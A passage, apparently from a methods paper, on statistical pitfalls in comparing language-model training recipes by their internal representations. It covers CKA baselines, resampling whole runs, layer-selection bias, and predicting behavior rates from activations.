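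A debiased version of CKA averages about zero for unrelated representations. Researchers can also estimate the chance level by shuffling the order of one model's prompts and recalculating the score. But a score above chance only shows that two models have something in common, as any two competent language models do. To claim that a recipe changed a representation, researchers need to show that models from different recipes differ more than replicates of one recipe do. They should test this by shuffling the recipe labels of whole runs, as with divergences between responses.

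A model with 5,000 neurons per layer produces 50 million activations at each layer over 10,000 prompts, but they all come from one training run. In the refusal study, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between models' projections by 0.401 at one location. When Chang and colleagues resampled prompts, the 95% interval was 0.384 to 0.418. When they resampled the three pretraining runs, it was 0.303 to 0.548, about seven times as wide. Even the wider interval is rough because there were so few runs.

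Picking the best result from many layers and token positions is also risky, because the best of many noisy correlations will look strong by chance. The refusal study had 112 combinations to choose from. Registering the chosen location and then testing it on new models, as Chang and colleagues did, removes this problem.

### When could activations replace some responses?

Before using a representation measure in place of behavioral samples, researchers should show that it predicts the behavior of new runs. They would fix the layer, position and direction using one set of runs, then predict how often the behavior occurs in other runs, including runs of every recipe they want to compare. A new recipe can change the relation between activations and behavior, for example if training penalizes the direction they measure. The predictions should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as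 the recipe's average rate.

Testing whether internal representations predict behavior takes more runs than most studies have. With ten runs, a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual rates has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Predictions about rare behaviors are even harder to check, because checking them requires measuring the true rates. Ordinary sampling is enough to measure how often a model refuses, but not to measure a deception that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

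A measure that passes could supplement sampled responses through prediction-powered inference. Activations would replace the judge labels, and sampled responses would replace the human labels. The reduction in variance depends on how strongly activations and responses correlate. With the correlation of 0.58 from the refusal study, the variance would fall by at most a third, and by less in practice because that correlation excludes sampling noise.

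Replicate training runs would still be necessary even if we could read a model's true rate of a behavior exactly from its activations. Doing so would remove sampling noise, as collecting unlimited responses would, but would leave the variance between runs unchanged.
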